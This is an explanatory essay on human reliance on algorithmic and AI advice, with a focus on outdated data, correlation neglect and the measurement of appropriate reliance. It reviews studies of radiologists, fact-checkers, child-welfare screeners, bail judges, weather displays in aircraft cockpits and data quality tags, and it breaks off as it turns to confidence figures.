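
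Emergency dispatchers often have facts that meet the third condition. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes dispatchers who send specialist teams to the most serious calls. They keep what the teams regularly report about their work, and their own sense of when each team will be free, only in their heads. Suppose an algorithm recommends a team 20 minutes away because its records show the nearest one as busy. A dispatcher who has just heard that the nearest team is finishing its job has good reason to override the recommendation.

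The case against overriding automated advice is weaker when its data is old, because two assumptions behind that case may then be false. Recht's argument depends on the future resembling the past, an assumption that fails if a follow-up clinic has opened since the model was trained. In Meehl's comparisons, the expert and the formula had the same information, whereas a crew at the door can see the building as it is today.

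The earlier example of 1,000 trips shows how this can change the result. The planner does better than the driver overall. If she always chose for herself, Grove and Meehl's arithmetic would therefore correctly show that her disagreements with the planner were usually mistakes. But an average over all the trips would hide the fact that she does better than the planner on the 100 trips with week-old road data.

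When the data is old, a person's own judgment may be out of date too. A firefighter may remember that a building was empty, but if she last worked in the area ten years ago, her memory is no more current than the register. A doctor whose sense of the risks comes from the years before the follow-up clinic opened will make the same mistake as the model. Grove and Meehl argue similarly that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians at another clinic, it would probably still be ahead after losing 10% in its new setting, and the clinicians' own experience may come from elsewhere too.

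If nobody has fresher facts, it is usually best to adjust the model's advice for its age. The rule of searching once an entry is four months old does this. A crew that follows the rule overrides the tool's advice by calculation, so the evidence that people see too many "broken legs" (exceptions that seem to justify overriding a model) is no reason to object.

### When the person and the model agree

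Suppose a firefighter believes a building is empty, and the tool's advice matches her belief. The match is reassuring if she walked past the building last week and saw bare rooms. But if her belief comes from a printed map that the city made from the same register the tool uses, both her belief and the advice rest on one inspector's visit. If the register entry is ten years old, the chance that someone is inside is still 27%, despite the match.

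Two independent opinions can be far more informative than one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag her and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

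If the doctor and the AI system both rely on the same old scan and always reach the same conclusion from it, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. Partial independence helps less than one might expect. If the system's flag repeats the doctor's half the time and is independent the other half, two flags raise the chance to only about 11%. A doctor who assumed full independence would believe it was 83%.

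Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when it makes advice harmful. They treat knowledge as a collection of clues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI system has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. If she is estimating a quantity and treats the system's estimate as independent of hers, her average squared error is proportional to

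1/T + 2λA/T²

where A is the number of clues the system has, and T adds together the system's clues, her own, and the number of clues that her general background knowledge is worth. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose a nurse is forecasting how many beds a ward will need tonight. Her knowledge of a typical night is as informative as ten clues, and she has ten more clues about tonight in particular. A computer model makes a forecast from five clues. If she already has one of those five, combining the two forecasts as though they were independent reduces her squared error by about 14%. If she already has four of them, combining the forecasts this way increases it by about 6%, whereas allowing for the overlap would reduce it by about 1%.

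If someone ignores overlap completely, advice from a weak model helps when λ is below one half and does harm when λ is above it. A stronger model can make up for high overlap. In the nurse's case, where λ is 0.8, the model would need more than 12 clues for its advice to do more good than harm.

Amin and colleagues also show that improving a model may leave the overlap unchanged. If a newer model picks up more clues from the same sources, the nurse will already have about the same share of them as before. The overlap falls if the model gains access to something new, such as live sensor readings. By the same reasoning, if the city replaced its tool with a more advanced one that used the same register, agreement between the tool and the printed map would be little more informative.

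The same research group extended the analysis to yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They added a measure of trust, β, which is 1 when a person gives the advice full weight. For someone who ignores overlap, a more capable system can lower accuracy when

λ > 1 − β/2

If she fully trusts the advice, the danger begins at an overlap of 0.5, but if she gives it only half weight, the danger begins at 0.75. Some distrust can therefore protect people who double-count, so a manager who persuades staff to trust a system more could make their decisions worse.

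Kong and colleagues then estimated trust from 643 people's answers to multiple-choice questions, given with help from either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both models from 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than people who had its help. The data provide little evidence about correlation neglect, the failure to allow for overlap, because the overlap was too small to show whether people allowed for it. The evidence for this neglect comes mostly from other experiments, many of them in economics.

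Overlap is also useful because someone who has seen the same information as the algorithm can spot a misread address or a symptom that the algorithm ignored. This may be why the emergency dispatchers wanted a good deal of overlap. They were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest whom to send, because they thought a person could oversee it properly only after reviewing the information from the call herself. But a dispatcher can't tell from that information whether it is out of date, so her agreement with the algorithm doesn't show that the information is current.

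### Measuring appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that nearly all used scores based on outcomes to judge whether people relied on advice appropriately. Ten used the simple kind mentioned earlier, which counts following any wrong advice as over-reliance.

Another ten used a more refined version, which needs the person's own answer before she sees the advice. It has two parts:

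relative AI reliance = times she switched to right advice ÷ times she began wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer ÷ times she began right and the advice was wrong

These measures leave out cases where the advice matched the person's first answer. The simpler approach counts someone as over-relying if they were already wrong and then received the same wrong advice, even though the advice didn't change their answer.

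Both approaches judge decisions by their outcomes, which is unfair to people like the driver whose bridge had just closed. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people with a rational benchmark instead. This benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how likely the person and the AI system are each to be right given that information, and follows whichever has the better expected result.

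Suppose the fire crew cannot check and has no clues such as a light. It follows the tool's advice not to search 2,000 buildings, 1,000 with entries made today and 1,000 with ten-year-old entries.

| Age of entry | Was anyone inside? | Buildings | Score based on outcomes | Score based on the rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made today | No | 990 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Made today | Yes | 10 | Over-reliance | Appropriate |
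| 10 years | No | 730 | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| 10 years | Yes | 270 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |

The two scores differ for 740 buildings. In ten of these, someone was inside but the entry was new, so the crew had no reason to search and was unlucky. The crew shouldn't have risked skipping the other 730, because their entries were old, even though nobody turned out to be inside. A trainer who judged the crew by outcomes would criticise it for the first group and praise it for the second.

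Outcome scores can also point to the wrong remedy. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no advice in 90 of 100 cases. A user follows all 10 wrong recommendations and 85 of the right ones, and rejects the other five. She makes 15 mistakes, 10 of them by following wrong advice, so her main problem seems to be over-reliance. Yet she would have made only 10 if she had always followed the system. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published experiments, where people did worse than the AI system alone but most of their losses seemed to come from accepting its errors.

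Their framework distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too seldom, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To tell them apart, the researchers calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if required to follow the advice exactly as often as the person did.

Suppose a crew's own instinct is to search every building, and the register lists 1,000 as vacant, 500 in entries made today and 500 in entries ten years old. An ideal crew would follow the advice and skip the 500 buildings with new entries, then search the rest, for a total loss of about 750. A second crew also follows the advice half the time but chooses at random. Its loss is about 4,000, nearly all from people it leaves in buildings with old entries. The second crew has no reliance loss, because it follows the advice as often as the ideal crew does.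 The difference of 3,250 comes from following the advice in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school entrance test questions with an AI system's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the system. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow its advice too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm. Telling people to trust the system less would have done little good, but showing them when it was likely to be wrong could have helped a lot.

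A rational benchmark is harder to calculate than an outcome score, because the researcher has to know how likely the advice is to be right in each kind of case and decide how bad each kind of mistake is. In a laboratory, she can estimate the probabilities from the data. But a city that has never re-inspected its vacant buildings doesn't know how quickly they become occupied again, so it can't tell how many of its crews' decisions were reasonable.

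The benchmark also depends on what the person could see. If the tool doesn't show when each entry was made, the crew can do no better than treat all 1,000 buildings alike. The average chance that someone is inside is 14%, so the crew should search them all, for a total penalty of 1,000. If the tool shows the dates, an ideal crew would reduce the penalty to 750.

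## How people weigh a model's advice against what they know

An ideal fire crew would rely on the register's newest entries and disregard its oldest. Experiments suggest that most people instead tend to give a model's advice about the same weight every time. When they do vary the weight, it is often for reasons that have little to do with how good the advice is likely to be.

### The same weight every time

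In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. The researchers suspected that people would average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Participants clearly tended to do this, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

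Suppose a baker forecasts how many loaves she will sell each day by averaging her own guess and an algorithm's. On an ordinary Tuesday, the algorithm forecasts 100 and she guesses 140. She has no information that the algorithm lacks, and 100 turns out to be right, so her forecast of 120 is 20 too high. On Saturday, a street festival will bring crowds. The algorithm has no information about festivals and forecasts 100 again. She guesses 200, which is right, but she averages the two numbers and bakes 150, which is 50 too few.

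The baker under-relies on the algorithm on Tuesday and over-relies on it on Saturday, although she gives it half the weight on both days. Changing the weight for both days wouldn't solve the problem. If she gave the algorithm three-quarters of the weight, Tuesday's error would halve to 10 loaves, but Saturday's would grow to 75. A constant weight also fails when the data is old. If the algorithm's sales figures end before an office block opened next door, she should give its forecasts much less weight than she used to.

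Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they showed people which inputs the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%, even when people couldn't see how the algorithm combined those inputs. From such a list, the baker might learn that the algorithm already allows for the weather but not for festivals, so she should adjust only for the festival. In a third experiment, they steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information, which reduced error by 34%. The baker would start from 100 on both days, add nothing on Tuesday and 100 on Saturday, and be right both times.

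A list of inputs would help a driver less if the route planner's data were old, because "road closures" would appear on the list whether the closure data was an hour or a week old.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, had already proposed a similar change for companies that feed people's forecasts into an algorithm. The company asks people how much the algorithm should adjust for information they have but the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking them for a full forecast. They proved that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. Suppose the baker's estimates of ordinary trade are typically off by 20 loaves and her estimates of a festival's effect by 10. If the two errors are independent, her full forecast will typically be off by about 22 loaves. If she gives only the adjustment, her error about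 ordinary trade doesn't enter the calculation.

A company could also combine people's forecasts with a model's by using a formula fitted to past forecasts, instead of letting people decide how much weight to give the model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether such a formula still works on topics it was not fitted to. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the formula did better on closing prices when fitted to other topics than when fitted to price questions, perhaps because it then had more data. It transferred less well to other topics, and some of the differences coincided with large changes in how people's forecasts related to the model's. The same problem could arise as a model's data ages, because the model's errors grow while those of people who follow the news may not.

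### Unfamiliar cases

As a model ages, it is used on more cases unlike those it was trained on. It would help if people relied on it less in such cases, but two experiments from 2021 give conflicting evidence about whether they do.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied covariate shift, the change in inputs described earlier. They found that people relied on the model more when the cases differed from its training data, even though it was less accurate on those cases. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this result surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

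Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that how people weigh a model's advice depends on the task. Participants used two sets of court records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release, and a set of short online biographies to identify each person's profession. The researchers trained the court models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the biography model only on texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged 20 cases with a model's help, ten like the training data and ten unlike it. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the younger defendants than on the older ones, and about 7 points less accurate on the shorter biographies than on the longer ones.

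People agreed with the model less often for younger defendants than for older ones, and they were less likely to go along with its mistakes. They agreed with it more often when the biographies were shorter.

One possible reason is that a short biography also gives the reader less to go on. How much people rely on a model probably depends on how well they think they could do without it, and a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for them. When records are outdated, the case is often hard only for the model. A crew standing outside a building with lit windows and a pram in the hall may easily tell that it is occupied, however old the register entry is.

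People gained little even where they became warier. In all three tasks, people with a model's help tended to do worse on familiar cases than the model alone. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the model. The court models were right about 68.4% and 65.5% of the older defendants, compared with 60.9% and 60.0% for people without help. A loss of 10 points would put both models below those human scores, so people would have more chance to improve on the models' results.

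Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details, such as age, and see how the prediction changed. Participants found this version of the court tools more useful, but they were no more accurate with it. In an exploratory follow-up, they were more likely to fixate on characteristics such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

The paper also criticizes the way much of this research tests people. Experimenters usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test people on the other. The test cases then resemble the training cases, so the model performs at its best and people have few errors to correct. Findings that people should defer more to a model may therefore apply less to a model that has been in use for years.

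### Judging a model by whether it agrees

People often get little feedback on whether a model was right. A college never finds out how an applicant it rejected would have done, and the results of a long-term investment may take decades to appear. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people decide how much to rely on a model in these situations.

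Participants had to predict whether someone at a real speed-dating event had wanted to see their date again. They read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They did this for 30 pairs without learning whether they or the model had been right. The researchers used a pilot study of 315 people to choose the first 20 cases, picking ones that people felt sure about and that at least 80% answered the same way, though that answer was sometimes wrong. Depending on the group, the model gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. The researchers then measured how willing people were to follow the model in the last ten cases.

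The more often the model had agreed with participants in the first 20 cases, the more they relied on it in the last ten. A second experiment was the same except that participants learned the model's accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Their reliance then depended mostly on this figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them.

A third experiment varied how sure people felt in the cases where they agreed and disagreed with the model. Disagreement in cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model if they had also felt sure in most of the cases where they agreed, but made no difference if they had been unsure in most of those cases.

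A model's agreement with a person's own judgment can be a reasonable clue to its accuracy. Suppose a woman is right in 80% of the cases she feels sure about, and each case has two possible answers. If a model's errors are unrelated to hers, it will agree with her in 74% of those cases if it is right 90% of the time, and in 56% if it is right only 60% of the time. But a perfect model would agree with her in just 80% of cases, while a model that made exactly her mistakes would agree in all of them, so she would judge the second one to be better.

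A person and a model are likely to make the same mistakes when both have old information, as in the earlier case of the printed map. If a driver hasn't heard that Commercial Street is closed, she may think a planner with this morning's closures is less reliable than one with last month's map. Knowing how accurate each planner is overall would help her choose between them, but she still wouldn't know when to doubt the one she chose.

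### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Professionals also have trouble combining a model's advice with their own knowledge. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, varied whether professional radiologists had an AI system's predictions and whether they had contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not uniformly improve them, even though such systems had matched human experts on various tasks.

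Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* quotes the study's explanation that radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. This is some of the best evidence from professionals for the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled.

Counting the same evidence twice and giving a model's advice too little weight are errors that can offset each other. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, and what she sees on the scan raises them to 3 to 1. The AI system's prediction, taken alone, would raise even odds to 4 to 1, because it rests on two clues that each double the odds. If she has already counted one of these clues, the prediction should only double her odds, to 6 to 1. Treating it as entirely new would quadruple them, to 12 to 1. But if she also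 underweights the prediction, so that it only doubles her odds, she reaches the correct odds of 6 to 1.

For the next patient, both of the AI system's clues might be new to her, perhaps because they come from an earlier scan she hasn't seen. The correct odds are then 12 to 1, but the same habit leads her to 6 to 1, so she gives the advice too little weight when it contains the most new information.

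People can also underuse advice without thinking badly of it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. GPT-4o gave its probability that each statement was true. When it was confident, people who saw its assessment were significantly less accurate than they would have been if they had followed it.

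The researchers compared two explanations. Suppose the system gives a 90% chance that a statement is true, and a participant has a hunch that it is false. Hunches like hers are right 60% of the time. If the true and false statements are equally common and her hunch is independent of the system's evidence, the chance that the statement is true is about 86%. She could wrongly conclude that it is false in either of these ways:

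| What she gets wrong | How reliable she thinks the system is | How reliable she thinks her hunch is | Her estimate that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Too little confidence in the system | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| Too much confidence in herself | 90% | 95% | 32% |

The fact-checkers' mistake was almost entirely that they overreacted to their own impressions. They responded to the AI system's assessments about as much as they should have. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky contrast this with the radiology study, which found too little confidence in the AI system. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Publishing a system's track record could help people who doubt the system, but it would probably do little for people who already accept the record and think they know better. They need to find out how often their own hunches are wrong.

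The researchers ran the experiment in mid-2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. They estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still leave a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. This estimate assumes that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. As earlier examples showed, that match is often the first thing to fail when a model's data gets old.

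### Whether advice stops people looking

People can correct outdated advice only if they have newer information, and they may not look for it once they have the advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that confident AI predictions made fact-checkers put in less effort. This had only a small effect on the accuracy of the fact-checkers' own information, and seeing the prediction still helped them on balance.

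Reduced effort seems to have done more damage in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters than in the fact-checking experiment, where the quality of people's own information changed little. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from applications that didn't make it obvious. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with a high-quality AI system became careless, missed some brilliant applicants and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality system or none.

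In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) worked out mathematically when advice can make decisions worse by changing what people look for afterwards. Their perfectly rational decision-maker receives advice, decides how much more information to buy, and then acts. They judge her by the quality of her decision and ignore what she spent on information, because a patient or customer usually sees only the decision.

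In this model, advice can lower the average quality of decisions when there are three or more possibilities, but not when there are only two, such as whether a statement is true or false. For example, a treatment might harm a patient, help slightly, or help a great deal. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip tests that would otherwise have been ordered and would have led to better decisions. With four possibilities, advice can also draw attention away from a distinction that matters a great deal and towards one that matters less. As advice becomes more informative, decision quality can fall before it rises.

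The result for two possibilities depends on the model's assumption that the loss from gathering information varies with how much uncertainty it removes, so someone who is nearly sure can settle the matter with little added loss. Many real checks add the same loss however sure the person is. The fire crew's thermal camera, for example, adds 0.2 every time, compared with 1 for a search and 50 for leaving someone inside.

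Suppose the crew has no register and one building in ten is occupied. Using the camera on every building is worthwhile, and the crew finds everyone. The city then introduces a tool that marks 1,000 of the buildings as vacant and is wrong about three of them. With so few of the marked buildings occupied, using the camera on them is no longer worthwhile, so the crew drives past. Its expected loss on these buildings falls from 203 to 150, but it leaves people in three buildings where the camera would have found them.

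This choice is rational given those figures, but it becomes dangerous if the crew keeps making it after the data goes out of date. After a year in which people move into 3% of the vacant buildings, about 33 of the 1,000 will be occupied. A crew that still leaves the camera in the truck will have an expected loss of about 1,650, compared with 233 if it used the camera. It also won't notice that the entries are going out of date, because it has stopped collecting the evidence that would show this.

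### Too little advice, or the wrong advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that people do badly with a model both because they follow its advice too rarely and because they can't tell its good advice from its bad. They reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people from ten datasets, covering skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time.

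People initially disagreed with the AI system in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% figure mostly reflects stubbornness rather than good judgment, since they usually kept their own answer whether or not the system was right.

In every 1,000 cases, there were about 210 in which the person disagreed and the AI system was right, and 130 in which the person disagreed and it was wrong. The table uses these figures to compare what people did with some alternatives:

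| How people respond to disagreement | Right answers when the AI system is right (210 cases) | Right answers when it is wrong (130 cases) | Total of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Switch as often as people did, but at random | 60 | 93 | 153 |
| What people did | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Always switch | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Switch only when the AI system is right | 210 | 130 | 340 |

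People did only slightly better than chance at choosing when to switch. They would have gained 35 right answers by always deferring to the AI system, and 165 by deferring only when it was right. Nobody could reach that second score, but the gap shows how much people could improve at telling good advice from bad. This result fits the law school test experiment reanalysed by Guo and colleagues, in which following advice on the wrong questions caused most of the harm.

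Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI system's advice directly with an arrangement in which a person answers without seeing the system's answer and, if the two disagree, a second person who hasn't seen it either breaks the tie. The tiebreaker arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate. When the AI system was right, tiebreakers agreed with it in 71% of disagreements, more than twice as often as people who received its advice directly. But they also agreed with it more often when it was wrong, rejecting its answer only 47% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the tiebreakers were right in about 210 of the 340 disagreements.

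This advantage depends on the AI system being right in most disagreements, which may stop being true as its data ages. If the numbers were reversed, with the system right in 130 disagreements and wrong in 210, and people behaved as before, those who received advice would be right 212 times and the tiebreakers 191 times. The advice recipients' stubbornness would become an advantage once the system was wrong in more than about 53% of disagreements. Urging staff to accept more advice could therefore be the right policy in the year a system is installed but the wrong one a few years later, even if the staff's own judgment hasn't changed.

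### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides unusual evidence of how people at work respond when a model's inputs are wrong. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the screener has had a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records about the family. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that the county will later have to remove the child from home. For some of the highest scores, a screener who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

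After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this accident to test whether people can recognise when a model is wrong. They compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

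The screeners were more likely to override a score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

They probably managed this because they had other information. A screener hears what the caller says about the child, which the score doesn't take into account, and she can look up the family's history herself. If the software has wrongly counted a long history of reports as zero, she can see that its low score doesn't fit the file, even if she doesn't know the software is faulty.

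The comparison is limited because the fault was an accident, so the researchers couldn't choose which families it affected, as they could have in an experiment. Whether screeners override wrong scores more often than correct ones is also a fairly weak test of their judgment, since they could pass it and still miss many of the wrong scores.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends a decision, which the judge can override. Researchers have trouble evaluating these decisions because they can see whether released defendants miss a hearing, but not whether detained defendants would have attended.

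The researchers got around this by using differences between judges. When courts assign cases more or less at random, different judges see similar defendants, and some release people whom others would detain. The outcomes for those released give an estimate of what would have happened with similar jailed defendants if they had been released. The researchers could then compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

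In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these overrides were no better than random. If 10 of every 100 defendants whom the algorithm would release are going to miss a hearing, a judge who detains 20 of the 100 at random can expect to jail two who would have missed a hearing and 18 who would have turned up.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information than the rest and were less likely to overreact to striking events. For example, a judge might learn in court that a defendant's sister will drive him to his hearings. This bears directly on whether he will turn up, and the algorithm may have no input for it. Another judge might overreact by detaining a defendant because someone accused of a similar offence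 was in the news last week for committing a crime on bail. That story is almost irrelevant to this defendant's risk, and the algorithm may already have taken his offence into account.

The Allegheny and bail studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether overrides improved on the algorithm overall. People can override wrong scores more often than correct ones and still do no better overall than the algorithm.

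Suppose, using invented numbers, that screeners handle 1,000 calls, 50 of which have a faulty score. They override 20 of the 50 faulty scores (40%) and 190 of the 950 sound ones (20%). Although they are twice as likely to override a faulty score, more than nine in ten of their overrides are of sound scores. The poor overrides can then outweigh the good ones, as in the earlier example of an expert's 100 disagreements with a formula.

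The Allegheny and bail studies begin to separate the two kinds. In both, the overrides that helped seem to have come from specific facts relevant to the outcome that the algorithm lacked or had wrong. Rank mattered less, since most judges did badly despite being highly trained. How strongly someone felt about a case was also a poor guide, and the fact-checkers' confidence in their own hunches suggests the same.

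The Allegheny result is encouraging about errors in how software calculates its inputs. The software had miscalculated them, so a screener who looked at the underlying records could see that the score didn't fit. But if the records had been out of date, she could not have told that from the records themselves, as with the dispatchers.

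## What warnings, data-age labels and abstention do to reliance

A child-welfare screener could tell that a record was old if her software showed when someone last checked it. Software can also rate the quality of its data, show how confident the model is, warn that a case is unusual, or decline to give advice. Each of these signals can improve people's decisions, but a badly designed one can make them more confident in old data.

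### The age of a weather picture

Many small aircraft have a screen that shows where it is raining, based on data from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars in the United States. A weather service combines readings from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and sends it to the aircraft. A label on the screen gives the mosaic's age in minutes so that pilots don't mistake it for a live view.

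In June 2012 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, warned pilots that the age label on in-cockpit weather radar displays can mislead them. The label gives the time since the service created the mosaic image, but the radar readings in the image are older. AIN's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (2012) quotes the board's warning that the weather shown will "ALWAYS be older than the age indicated on the display". HeliHub's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert on Limitations of In-Cockpit Weather Radar Displays* (2012) puts the difference at up to 20 minutes.

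Hughes (2018), a writer for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that making the mosaic may take five to 15 minutes and sending it to the cockpit can take five more. The label may count only the time since the mosaic was finished. Suppose the radars take their readings at 2:00, the service finishes the mosaic at 2:12, and a pilot looks at it at 2:17. The label reads 5 minutes, but the readings are 17 minutes old. If a storm is moving towards her at 30 knots, it is now 8.5 nautical miles closer than the picture shows. Even a pilot who allowed for the five minutes on the label would expect it to be only 2.5 nautical miles closer.

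Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* points out that a new radar mosaic may include readings from radars that haven't sent fresh data since the last one. No single age is right for the whole mosaic, so the safest label would give the age of its oldest reading.

The NTSB's alert described two fatal accidents, including a helicopter crash near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the crew had seen a weather picture marked as one minute old.

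Pilots have had plenty of guidance about the delay since then, but it hasn't prevented further accidents. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, Roger Cox, a former NTSB investigator, describes a crash near Bishop, Georgia, in March 2020. A controller offered the pilot a route through a line of storms. The pilot objected that it led into a build-up of cloud, and said he could see a gap to fly straight through. His weather picture may have been ten minutes old or more, and in ten minutes the storms, moving east at 25 knots, would have travelled about four nautical miles. The gap wasn't there, and he and his two passengers died. The NTSB concluded that he had relied on outdated weather information.

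Pilots may also pay little attention to the time label. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Ahlstrom and Suss, 2014), an FAA study, 60 pilots looked at pairs of weather pictures, one after the other, and reported whether anything had changed. They noticed 89% to 94% of the time, depending on the style of display, when an area of rain appeared or disappeared, but only 13% to 20% of the time when the time label did. A pilot who wants to know the picture's age can still look for the label, and the study didn't test whether pilots notice when the number on it changes. But if most pilots don't notice when the label disappears, it is unlikely to alert someone who isn't already wondering how old the data is. Fading the rain areas as they get older might work better, because pilots do look at those.

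### Ratings of data quality

A label can also rate how accurate the data is. Researchers call these ratings data quality tags. The tags are meant to help people who didn't collect the data and don't know its weaknesses.

In an early experiment, Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999) gave one group data with no quality ratings, another data with two-level ratings, and a third data with ratings on a numerical scale. When the options were clearly different, the ratings changed which one people preferred, and people still agreed on a favourite. Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, found that professionals used quality ratings more than novices did.

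Fisher and colleagues nevertheless recommended giving the ratings to managers without experience in the particular field. This makes sense if general experience and knowledge of the data have different effects. An experienced manager who is new to a set of sales records probably knows how to use a warning about them, and has no other way to learn that the records are unreliable.

*The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process* (Price and Shanks, 2011) reviews these experiments and a third from 2002. In all three, people used tags less when they had little experience or a complicated task, which the researchers attributed to having too much information to deal with. But the tags had only a one-word label, such as "reliability", and Price and Shanks suspected that people had interpreted them in different ways.

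They therefore designed clearer tags and tested them on 62 postgraduate students. Each student chose a flat to rent from a database of 100, using software that ranked the flats. Some saw a traffic light beside each kind of information, and the light for commuting time was red, meaning inaccurate. The researchers set up the data so that one flat looked best if the commuting times were right, but less attractive to anyone who took the red light into account.

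The tags made no significant difference to which flat people preferred. Of the 33 students who saw them, only two left commuting time out of their search because it was unreliable. In the version where the software added up each flat's scores, students with tags took about 54% longer to decide. The share who chose the most popular flat also fell in that version, from 80% without tags to 50% with them, but even that drop wasn't statistically significant. The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

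Nearly all the students had understood the red light. They used commuting time anyway because it mattered to them and they had nothing better. One said it "was all that was available", and another assumed the figure was probably not far off. Several planned to visit the flats and check the journey themselves.

Some of these responses are reasonable. Someone might use a doubtful commuting time to draw up a shortlist, then check it by making the journey before signing a lease. Ignoring the figure completely would also be a mistake. Suppose the average commute is 35 minutes, a listing gives 15, and listed times have a correlation of 0.5 with real ones. If listed and real times have the same average and spread, the formula given earlier for old patient counts gives a best estimate of 35 + 0.5 × (15 − 35) = 25 minutes. A red light shows that the 15-minute figure is unreliable, but the user would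 need to know the typical error to work out the 25-minute estimate.

Users may also want to know where a rating comes from. When Price and Shanks interviewed nine people about decisions they made at work, one said she wouldn't trust a quality rating without an explanation of how it was derived.

### Confidence figures

With a data label, the user still has to work out how likely the advice is to be right. A confidence figure is supposed to give that likelihood.

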